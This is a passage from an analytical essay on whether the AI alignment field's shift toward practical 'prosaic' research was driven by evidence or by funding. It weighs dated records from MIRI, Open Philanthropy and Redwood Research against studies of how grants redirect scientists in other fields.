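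| 2025 | Second survey also favours practical work, by March (exact) | $351 million in commitments (exact) | About 600 people (exact) | 744 (exact) |
| 2026 | Leike more optimistic than ever, January (exact) | Over $1 billion in expected commitments (interval) | Unknown | 999, without NeurIPS (exact) |

(The commitments from 2024 onwards include security and fieldbuilding, so they don't continue the 2023 figure.)

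Nine of the eleven entries for papers are exact, as are eight of the entries for grants. Only two of the entries for jobs are exact, so the records are poorest for salaries.

The beliefs column is weaker evidence than its seven exact entries suggest, because each dates a statement or a survey rather than a change of mind. The only changes the column dates are three losses of confidence, two at MIRI and one at Redwood Research, a non-profit that does practical alignment research. It records nobody moving from theory to prosaic work. There is no single answer for the whole field, but some groups left better records than others.

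### Early advocates of prosaic work

Early advocates of prosaic alignment stated their views before the largest early grant, which Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared nine months before the grant, and Christiano's essay appeared four months before it.

This order depends on which funding we count. The Future of Life Institute ran a call for proposals on AI safety in 2015, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. If we count that call, money came about a year before *Concrete Problems*. But according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Amodei helped review the first round of applications that spring, so he presumably already had opinions about which research deserved support.

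Company salaries are a bigger gap in the evidence, because Christiano and Amodei both worked at OpenAI by the time of its grant and no public record shows when either first discussed a job there. The beliefs on record are also mainly that prosaic work was important, not that it was tractable. Belief in its importance therefore came before the main funder's large grant, but the data can't show whether belief in its tractability did.

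Christiano's later career doesn't fit a purely financial explanation. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in April 2021, he said he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. Open Philanthropy lists grants of $265,000 and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, where he went next. Redwood, which started the same year, received about $20 million from the same funder in 2021 and 2022. The comparison is rough, because a small group of theorists needs less money and Christiano's theory still concerned machine-learning systems. But he moved away from the kind of work that attracted the larger grants.

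### The main funder

At Open Philanthropy, belief came before money. Before making its first grant to MIRI, in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2016), it asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's recent research. Open Philanthropy reported a strong consensus among the advisers that agent foundations was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years. Seven months later it made the $30 million grant to OpenAI.

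These beliefs were not independent of the early advocates'. The four advisers were Christiano, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had just written *Concrete Problems* with two other researchers. A dataset that listed the advocates and the funder separately would count some of the same opinions twice.

Still, rivalry alone doesn't explain the advisers' criticism of MIRI. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work. The outside reviewers also mostly found the research unimpressive, and Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand it for himself. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the research was good, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

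The decision may also have changed the field's average opinion through turnover. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, nearly all presumably sympathetic to theory. That would have enlarged a field of about 30 people by 13 to 20 percent. The real effect was smaller, because MIRI had other donors. When MIRI (2016) announced the $500,000 grant on 6 September, it still planned to double its research team.

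Over the next four years, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money without becoming much more confident in its research. In October 2017 it awarded $3.75 million over three years. The main reason, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), was that a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. Most of the advice Open Philanthropy received still left it sceptical.

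In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy described the basic case for and against MIRI as similar to before, and a committee set the amount. It gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant. Yet its annual support had risen almost ninefold, from $500,000 to $4.38 million. Anyone who inferred its beliefs from those amounts would conclude that it had come to favour theoretical research.

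### MIRI and the established theorists

MIRI lost confidence in its main research project in the same year it received its largest grant to date. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) dates the grant to February 2020. MIRI (2020) announced the grant on 27 April and expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60 percent of its budget for two years.

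In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (21 December 2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Part of the reason was that progress seemed too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment looked.

A shortage of money doesn't explain this. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 and spent slightly over $7.4 million, but it chose not to hold a winter fundraiser because support had been strong and its plans were unsettled. Five months later, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced a gift of $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. The gift didn't restore MIRI's confidence, judging by Yudkowsky's pessimism in September.

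In December 2019 MIRI had described its progress as steady, though its concrete results were disappointing. Its loss of confidence can only be dated to the following year. The award came that February, so the doubts may have started before or after it, but they grew while the money was arriving. Two years of secure funding may have made it safe to admit failure, which could explain when MIRI published its doubts but wouldn't explain why it had them.

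MIRI's 2020 announcement concerned the failure of a project to build alignable AI on foundations other than those of current machine learning. Theoretical work continued alongside that project, and Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy published new frameworks that year, so it would be a mistake to code the announcement as MIRI giving up on agent foundations. MIRI's leaders also didn't convert to prosaic alignment, and they remained "quite pessimistic" about most other proposals.

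Some of MIRI's staff were already doing prosaic work. Hubinger thought his biggest project of 2020 was probably an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, which covered the leading prosaic approaches. According to Redwood Research's staff profile *Buck Shlegeris*, Shlegeris worked at MIRI before starting empirical research at Redwood in mid-2021. Neither record shows when the researcher's beliefs changed or what other jobs were available to him.

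MIRI, the best-known employer of theorists, was also hiring during much of the turn. Its research team grew from about 11 people at the end of 2017 to 20 in early 2020, though prosaic jobs may have grown faster.

So the one well-documented loss of confidence among established theorists followed poor results and happened while money was plentiful. We can't tell from the data whether belief or money came first for theorists who moved to prosaic work.

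MIRI's later move to policy had a different cause. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) explains that MIRI made policy and communications its priorities during 2023 because it had less hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had become more willing to discuss extinction. ChatGPT contributed to the last two developments, so this is a fairly clear case of a new model changing an organisation's plans.

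Not everyone at MIRI agreed. In a footnote, one person argued for keeping a substantial focus on research and hiring more empirical researchers. The update doesn't mention funding as a reason for the change. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, but that was more than two years after the move.

### Redwood Research

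Redwood started in June 2021 and began its first project in early August. Shlegeris described it in *Redwood Research’s current project*, posted on 21 September. The team was trying to modify a fiction-writing language model so that it would never describe anyone getting injured. By early October Redwood had ten staff.

Its founders generally favoured prosaic approaches. They expected practical research to be a big part of making alignment succeed, and wanted to do valuable work that nobody else would do. One team member also gave a rare numerical estimate of tractability, guessing that AI had a 25 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and that the figure would be 15 percent with twice as much good alignment research and 35 percent with half as much. The team member made up the last two numbers on the spot, and the estimate covered all alignment research motivated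 by such risks, not just prosaic work.

The date of Redwood's first funding is unknown, so it is unclear whether these beliefs and jobs came before the money. Good Ventures lists its $8.79 million grant to Redwood under November 2021, when the ten people were already at work, which suggests that they did. But somebody must have paid for those first months, and Open Philanthropy reports four grants that year, totalling $9.42 million. If the other $630,000 was start-up money, which is only a guess, it would have covered ten people for four months at an annual cost of about $189,000 each.

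Even an earlier grant date might not show whether beliefs or money moved first. Redwood's board included Christiano, an early advocate of prosaic alignment, and Karnofsky, a leader of the main funder, so both were involved before November. The data can't show whether the founders persuaded the funder or the funder encouraged them to start.

Redwood's later change of mind is better documented. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $10.7 million over 18 months. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall losing confidence in mechanistic interpretability late that year. The team had developed a way to score explanations of how a model works, and several published explanations scored poorly.

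Greenblatt had also studied how small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found many overlapping rules that he couldn't summarise simply. By December Shlegeris doubted that this kind of research deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and he now thinks they should have skipped it. Both men recalled these events years later, so the date is less certain than MIRI's.

MIRI and Redwood had very different research programmes, but both lost confidence in them after disappointing results and soon after receiving a large grant. This supports part of the evidence account, because results changed the researchers' beliefs without financial pressure to change them. But both grants were for general support, so the organisations could spend the money on other work. A researcher with a grant for one topic would have had more to lose by admitting that it wasn't working. Organisations that changed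 their opinions to please a funder would also be unlikely to say so publicly.

### People who entered after 2022

The data can't show whether belief or money came first for people who entered the field after 2022, because nobody surveyed them before they had jobs or surveyed the applicants who failed to get one.

Some evidence hints that belief came first. In October 2021, when the field had only about 100 people, one of Redwood's staff guessed that 30 to 100 more would start alignment research if the right institutions existed. The shortage of jobs for engineers in 2023 also suggests this. But these are impressions from people who wanted the field to grow. Even if the impressions were right, employers still decided which willing candidates entered the field and what most of them worked on.

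Paper counts don't settle the question either. Safety papers at the three main conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals led to awards in April 2022, and ChatGPT was released that November. The next table gives the approximate number of months from each event to each conference's submission deadline.

| Conference | Deadline | After the call | After the awards | After ChatGPT |
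|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | September 2022 | 11 | 5 | 2 before |
| ICML 2023 | January 2023 | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | May 2023 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| ICLR 2024 | September 2023 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| ICML 2024 | Start of February 2024 | 27 | 22 | 14 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 2024 | 31 | 25 | 18 |

Suppose researchers take one to two years to respond to an event with a finished paper. The timing of the awards then fits papers at two of the three 2024 conferences, ICLR and ICML, while the timing of ChatGPT's release fits papers at ICML and NeurIPS. The events were less than eight months apart and plausible delays vary by a full year, so yearly paper counts can't separate their effects.

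The size of the increase is more informative. The conferences accepted 322 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2022. At the rate that Sattari and colleagues found in biomedicine, the $14.5 million in awards would have produced about 116 papers over three years. Even if all of those had appeared at these conferences in 2024, they would account for only about a third of the increase. Machine-learning researchers publish faster than biomedical researchers, but the awards went to only 24 named people. ChatGPT reached everyone in the field, so it is a better explanation for growth on this scale.

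That still wouldn't show whether belief or money came first, since ChatGPT could have moved both. It also can't easily explain why the number of papers had already doubled in 2023, unless people wrote them in less than six months.

The submission deadline for ICLR 2023 came two months before ChatGPT's release. If the share of safety papers was already higher at that conference than at ICLR 2022, something other than ChatGPT must have started the growth.

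### The same comparisons with other dates

The next table starts with the conclusions that follow from dating funding from the call for proposals, where there was one, and assuming that every organisation has always been its present size. It then shows the results of two other rules, using award dates and assuming that each organisation grew steadily.

| Conclusion | With award dates | With steady job growth |
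|---|---|---|
| Early advocates stated their views before the OpenAI grant | Survives | No effect |
| The main funder doubted theory before its large prosaic grants | Survives | No effect |
| MIRI lost confidence while it was well funded | Survives | No effect |
| ChatGPT fits the 2024 jump in papers better than the 2021 call does | Fails | No effect |
| Most jobs came before ChatGPT | No effect | Reverses |
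| Jobs grew about two years before papers | No effect | The lead disappears |

The first three conclusions are the most secure. The OpenAI grant and the two relevant MIRI grants did not come from the 2021 call, so changing the call's date does not affect them. The MIRI result also holds whether the 2020 grant is dated from its award in February or its announcement in April.

The date rule matters much more for papers. Only one of the three 2024 conferences falls one to two years after the call, while two fall one to two years after ChatGPT's release. Two of the 2023 conferences do fit the call. An investigator who counted from the call would probably credit it with the doubling in 2023 and ChatGPT with the larger jump in 2024. Counting from the awards, which came about six months after the call, removes ChatGPT's advantage in 2024.

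Neither rule is obviously better. The call date makes sense if researchers chose new topics in order to apply, and the award date makes sense if they couldn't start without the money.

The conclusions about jobs depend entirely on how the headcounts are reconstructed. Safety's share of conference papers passed half of its 2025 level in 2024. The number of jobs passed half of its 2025 level in 2022 if organisations were always their present size, but in 2024 if they grew steadily.

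The same choice affects the estimate of how many people entered after 2022. Jobs added since then make up about 36 percent of the 2025 total under the first method and 74 percent under the second. Counting newcomers who replaced people who left would raise both figures.

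## What the order of events can and cannot show

Even a well-established order of events shows only what came first. Suppose a researcher praises prosaic work in May and receives a grant for it in October. If the dates are right, the October payment did not cause the May statement. But the researcher may have been expecting the grant, and an investigator must rule that out before concluding that money played no part. To show that the opinion led to the grant, the investigator needs evidence that the funder knew of the opinion and acted on it, and that no third event would have produced both anyway. If the grant instead comes in May and the praise in October, the grant caused the praise only if the researcher would not have praised the work without it.

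Around 1970, economists had a similar argument about whether changes in the money supply drive booms and recessions, and some cited the fact that money tended to move first. The Yale economist James Tobin replied that leads and lags are "no evidence about causation whatsoever". He built one model in which money caused nothing and another in which it drove the business cycle, then compared the timing that each produced. Hoover observes in *The causal direction between money and prices* that Tobin and his opponent Milton Friedman both seem to have thought of causation as control. On that view, the question for alignment is whether researchers would have said something different if funders had spent their money differently, and dates are only indirect evidence about that.

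### A common cause at two speeds

A common cause, such as a surprising new model, can affect researchers' posts months before it affects grants. Seeing this order repeatedly wouldn't reveal that neither change caused the other. If every new model led to posts after one month and grants after eight, beliefs would move seven months before money each time, and Granger's test would show that beliefs predict money.

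Supporters of the evidence account can reply that the common cause of researchers' agreement and the grants is often evidence. If a new model persuaded researchers, their agreement still reflects what they saw, even if that agreement didn't influence the grants. This reply is weaker for an event like ChatGPT's release, which also made AI research more fashionable and better paid.

To separate these explanations, an investigator needs a case in which only some researchers' funding changed. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 comes close. Its grant recipients lost funding for reasons unrelated to alignment, while researchers with other funders kept theirs. Both groups saw ChatGPT soon afterwards. If those who lost their grants then moved towards the topics that Open Philanthropy preferred, and the others did not, ChatGPT would be a poor explanation for the difference. The groups would be small,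 though, and the people FTX chose may already have been unusual.

### Money in prospect

*Timing relationships between movements of monetary and national income variables*, a Bank of England article, uses Christmas cards to explain why something that comes first isn't necessarily the cause. Their circulation rises before Christmas because people know that Christmas is coming. Researchers can anticipate funding in the same way. For example, someone might have read Open Philanthropy's draft call in August 2021, written favourably about interpretability in September, and won an award the following April. The opinion would have come seven months before the award, but a month after the draft call gave the first sign of funding.

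The date to use is therefore when the researcher first had reason to expect money. That date can be found if the expectation came from a public draft, but usually not if it came from a private conversation.

Anticipation may be common in other sciences. Mancuso and Broström (*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, 2026) studied calls from a Swedish foundation that chose the topic of each call. Their working paper, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), describes 21 calls and 1,234 applications. They measured how closely each scientist's papers resembled the text of the call, from five years before it to five years after, and compared applicants with similar scientists who had not applied.

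Applicants moved slightly further towards the topic than non-applicants, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Rejected applicants moved almost as far, and winners moved no further than rejected applicants. Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives people ideas and contacts that they keep using. But they could not rule out that people applied because they were already moving towards the topic.

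If applying does change people's research, comparing winners with losers will miss much of a funder's influence, because both groups respond to the offer. The comparison could show no effect even if the prospect of money had changed every applicant's work. An investigator would need to know what applicants and non-applicants were writing before they heard about the call for applications.

### Hiring people who already agree

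Hiring can change average opinion without changing anyone's mind, and recording when each person formed their belief won't reveal this. Suppose a laboratory hires 18 believers in prosaic alignment and two sceptics from 100 applicants who were evenly split. All 18 held their view before the laboratory paid them, so the order of events would seem to support the evidence account, even though believers made up 50 percent of applicants and 90 percent of hires. Detecting this effect requires knowing the views of the whole applicant pool, and even those are an imperfect guide because sceptics rarely apply for work they consider hopeless.

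Small differences in early funding can also affect who stays in a field. Williams, in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, reports that applicants who scored just below the line for an early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it, partly because they applied for less funding later. If reviewers scored theoretical proposals slightly lower than prosaic ones, a field could lose many of its theorists without anyone refuting their ideas.

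Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding line could also help test the incentive account. The two groups should be similar in ability and in what they believed when they applied. If their opinions about tractability differed several years later, the award would be a likely reason. The investigator would also have to follow people who left the field, because otherwise the comparison would mix changes in people's opinions with changes in who stayed.

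### Funders have beliefs too

A grant that comes before a researcher's change of mind still depends on what somebody at the funder believed. Suppose a funder's staff read a paper in March and offer grants in June. In August, researchers who read the same paper say they agree with it. The money came before the researchers' statements, but the earlier paper could explain both.

Supporters of the incentive account can accept this and still object to how outsiders count opinions. If 100 researchers adopt one funder's view to get grants, their agreement adds no evidence for that view, even if the funder is right.

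One test would be to compare researchers whose funders disagreed with each other. If researchers who had seen the same results tended to share their own funders' views, funding or selection would be the likely explanation. If they held similar views regardless of what their funders preferred, shared evidence would be more likely. This test is difficult in alignment because so much of the philanthropic money came from Open Philanthropy, some of it through other funders. The best comparison would be with people paid by donors who made their own funding decisions.

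### Money that pays for experiments

A grant can also pay for experiments that later change people's minds, as Open Philanthropy hoped its 2021 call for proposals would by funding measurements of risk. Funding then comes before the change in belief, as the incentive account predicts, but the evidence account correctly explains why beliefs changed.

Nobody sees the results of experiments that went unfunded. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, point out that it is often hard to tell whether an area with little research lacks good opportunities or just money. Funders may avoid an area because it has made little progress, when the lack of progress may itself be due to a lack of funding.

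Azoulay and Li discuss Alzheimer's disease, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for many years mainly funded research on one hypothesis, that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid cause the disease. This held back work on other ideas. Someone who compared the published evidence would probably have found more in favour of amyloid, partly because more people were studying it. But by the time Azoulay and Li wrote, drug candidates based on amyloid had repeatedly failed, and researchers were increasingly turning to other hypotheses. The NIH's choice of which hypothesis to fund had not determined the results of the tests.

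A fair comparison of alignment research directions would record how many years of work went into each and what that work produced, including the failures. It would also help to know whether researchers without grants for prosaic alignment research found its results as convincing as grant recipients did.

### How much one observed order is worth

Because of these problems, the recorded order is hard to predict from either account. Under the evidence account, belief should come before money, but the money may be recorded first because researchers may wait months to state their views publicly. Under the incentive account, money should come first, but a researcher may make a statement before the recorded grant because they expected the grant or already had a company salary.

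Suppose an investigator finds that a stated belief came before the money. The investigator judges that this order had a probability of 0.7 under the evidence account and 0.5 under the incentive account. Someone who thought the two accounts equally likely beforehand should multiply the odds by the ratio of those probabilities:

0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4

Odds of 1.4 to 1 are a probability of 1.4/2.4, or about 58 percent. That is up from 50 percent at even odds, a shift too small to settle the question. The next table compares this result with three others, using invented probabilities.

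| Observation | Probability under the evidence account | Probability under the incentive account | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated belief came first | 0.70 | 0.50 | 58 to 42 |
| The same, if dating errors reverse one order in five | 0.62 | 0.50 | 55 to 45 |
| Money came first | 0.30 | 0.50 | 37.5 to 62.5 |
| Belief changed within six months of a named result, before any offer of money | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89 to 11 |

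Better dates improve the result by only three points in this example. A sharper prediction improves it much more. Supporters of the evidence account could predict that researchers who worked with a particular result would change their minds within six months of it, before any funder offered them money. This might not happen even if the evidence account is true, so its probability under that account is only 0.4. Under the incentive account it would be a coincidence, with a probability of 0.05. The ratio is 8, so if the prediction came true, even odds would become 89 to 11 in favor of the evidence account. If it failed, they would become 39 to 61.

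More cases would help if they were independent. Five independent cases, each with a ratio of 1.4, would have a combined ratio of about 5.4, turning even odds into 84 to 16. But in alignment, the same few people often advised the funder, wrote the early papers and joined the new organisations. Five records that go back to one conversation among them provide little more evidence than one record.

Adding a common cause as a third possibility weakens the result further. Suppose each explanation starts with a probability of one-third, and the observed order has a probability of 0.7 under both the evidence account and a common cause. Those two explanations each rise to 37 percent, while the incentive account falls to 26 percent. The order counts slightly against the incentive account but can't distinguish between the other two.

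### What order can settle

Tobin was discussing whole economies, where nobody can say when each person first expected more money. With individuals, dates can rule some causes out. Money can't have caused a statement made before there was any prospect of funding. Christiano did not write his 2016 essay because of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals. Likewise, a belief can't have caused a grant that came before it. If a researcher came to believe that prosaic work was tractable because of ChatGPT, that belief did not lead to the awards of April 2022.

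These conclusions don't rule out that the prospect of a job influenced Christiano's essay, or that the funder acted on a belief other people already held.

Money cannot explain a researcher's first endorsement of an approach if it came before they had any prospect of funding for it, so counting these cases limits how many endorsements money can explain. Suppose 28 of 40 researchers eventually endorse prosaic work. Twelve did so before they had any prospect of funding for it, ten did so afterwards, and the order is unclear for the other six. Money can then explain at most 16 of the 28 first endorsements (57 percent), and it may explain none.

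The same reasoning limits how much the evidence can explain. If 20 of the 28 had endorsed prosaic work before the InstructGPT results, those results can explain at most eight endorsements. Neither limit applies to why people kept their views. Without a salary, some of the 12 early supporters might have lost interest or left the field.

### Whether scientists change direction for money

The calculation started from even odds, but research on other sciences can suggest a better starting point. Most of that research measures changes in what scientists study, which is easier to observe than what they believe.

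Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside grants. The physicists adapted their research to get funding, which affected its content, including its quality and how innovative it was. Leading scientists used different strategies from the rest. In a later review, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023), Laudel lists changing the content of research as only one of four kinds of response. Researchers can also try to change the funding available to them, find money in other ways, or use what they have differently.

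Laudel, Thomas and Ramos-Vielba (2022), in *Hunting or gathering; feasting or starving?*, found that some early-career researchers who were short of funds adapted what they studied, while some established researchers drew on several sources of funding. This suggests that the effects of funding are likely to be strongest among researchers with few other ways to support their work.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), by the economist Kyle Myers, estimates how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic. Myers looked at how much was on offer, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and who applied. He estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for a 30 percent change of direction, which is more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants.

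An earlier abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a change of one standard deviation, which it called "qualitatively small", at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits that figure but still concludes that even small changes are expensive.

Money also affected who applied much less than past work did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), having past work in the top percentile for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a researcher applied as being at the 80th percentile. Calls on chosen topics therefore seem to attract mostly people who already do similar research, which makes recruitment a more plausible effect of funding than conversion.

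Myers measured the effect of winning a grant by comparing proposals of equal quality that had different chances of success because of unrelated budget limits. This was possible because the NIH has scientists in the same subject review proposals together, but those proposals compete for money from different institutes. Winners' later papers were closer to the chosen topic than losers' were, but the difference faded after four or five years.

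Other studies also cast doubt on the lasting effects of targeted funding. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, examined 10,475 grant recipients in the UK. Those with grants on topics chosen by the funder changed direction more than those who proposed their own topics, but both groups tended to return to their old interests when the money ended. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence from Norway and Switzerland that targeted grants changed researchers' topics more than open grants did.

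If Myers's estimate applied to alignment, Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, whose original awards averaged about $600,000 per named recipient, would have led few people to change their research direction by 30 percent. But alignment researchers were probably cheaper to redirect than established biomedical scientists with specialised laboratories. Azoulay and Li take Myers's results to suggest that younger scientists would cost less to redirect, and much of the alignment field was new. Many newcomers had no earlier alignment topic to give up.

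Laudel extends her 2006 findings to fields that need expensive resources and have moved from regular budgets to outside funding. The findings therefore apply better to university researchers experimenting on large models than to theorists, who need fewer such resources. None of these studies measured the effect of a permanent job at an AI company. Grant recipients may return to old interests after a few years, but an employee whose salary continues has less reason to.

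The studies also don't show that scientists who changed topics changed their minds. Scientific American's *If you study prostitutes, would you tell the NIH?* describes the sociologist Joanna Kempner's interviews with researchers who study sensitive subjects. Some said they were more likely to include research on sexual abstinence because they thought the NIH would like it, though they saw little scientific value in studying abstinence education.

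Sometimes researchers change only how they describe their work. Science|Business' *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (2006) discusses Jane Calvert's finding that scientists stressed the industrial relevance of their work when it would help them win grants, but called it pure research when asked how it could help a business. If alignment researchers do the same, their papers and public statements will make it seem that money has changed more minds than it has.

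### Evidence that would add most to the dates

The most useful people to study are those whose income did not depend on their views, such as a tenured mathematician who follows alignment without seeking grants for it. If such people came to favour prosaic work at about the same time as grant recipients, and for the same reasons, money was probably not necessary for the change. They may still have deferred to colleagues who did receive grants, so an investigator should ask what persuaded them. Financial incentives are an even weaker explanation when a change of mind led to the loss of a job, as Garriga-Alonso's did.

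Private records from the time can show that a researcher changed their view earlier than their public writing suggests, and for a different reason. For example, a researcher might tell a friend that interpretability is where the jobs are, then write a public post about its scientific promise. The investigator should ask for all relevant messages from a period chosen in advance. Otherwise, people may share only the messages that make them look independent.

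Rejected applications show what people wanted to study even without being paid for it. If most rejected applicants did the prosaic work anyway, something other than the grant kept them interested. Their proposals are weaker evidence of belief, because applicants write what they hope will succeed. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, found that the arguments in grant proposals changed as competition for project funding increased. An investigator should compare each proposal with what its author wrote before the call and did after the rejection.

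A funder could get stronger evidence by choosing at random among applications of nearly equal quality. Azoulay and Li recommend randomised experiments to find out which funding practices work. The funder could ask all applicants how tractable they think prosaic alignment is, then ask again a year after the awards. If about half of the applicants believe it is tractable, an experiment with 50 winners and 50 losers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 28 percentage points between the groups in the share who believe this. The experiment would measure the effect of receiving money but not of hoping for it, which would require surveying potential applicants before announcing the call.

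When a researcher cites a specific result as a reason, it is much more useful than a general remark that experiments are going well, because an investigator can date the result. If the result later turns out to be wrong, the investigator can also see whether the researcher reconsiders.

The best evidence would be a researcher's advance statement of what would change their mind. Suppose a researcher writes in January that they will take prosaic work seriously if a new method detects at least 80 percent of the hidden faults in a test model. In March the method detects 85 percent, and in April the researcher changes position. A job offer in February could still explain the change, but if no offer or grant was in prospect, the March result is a much better explanation.
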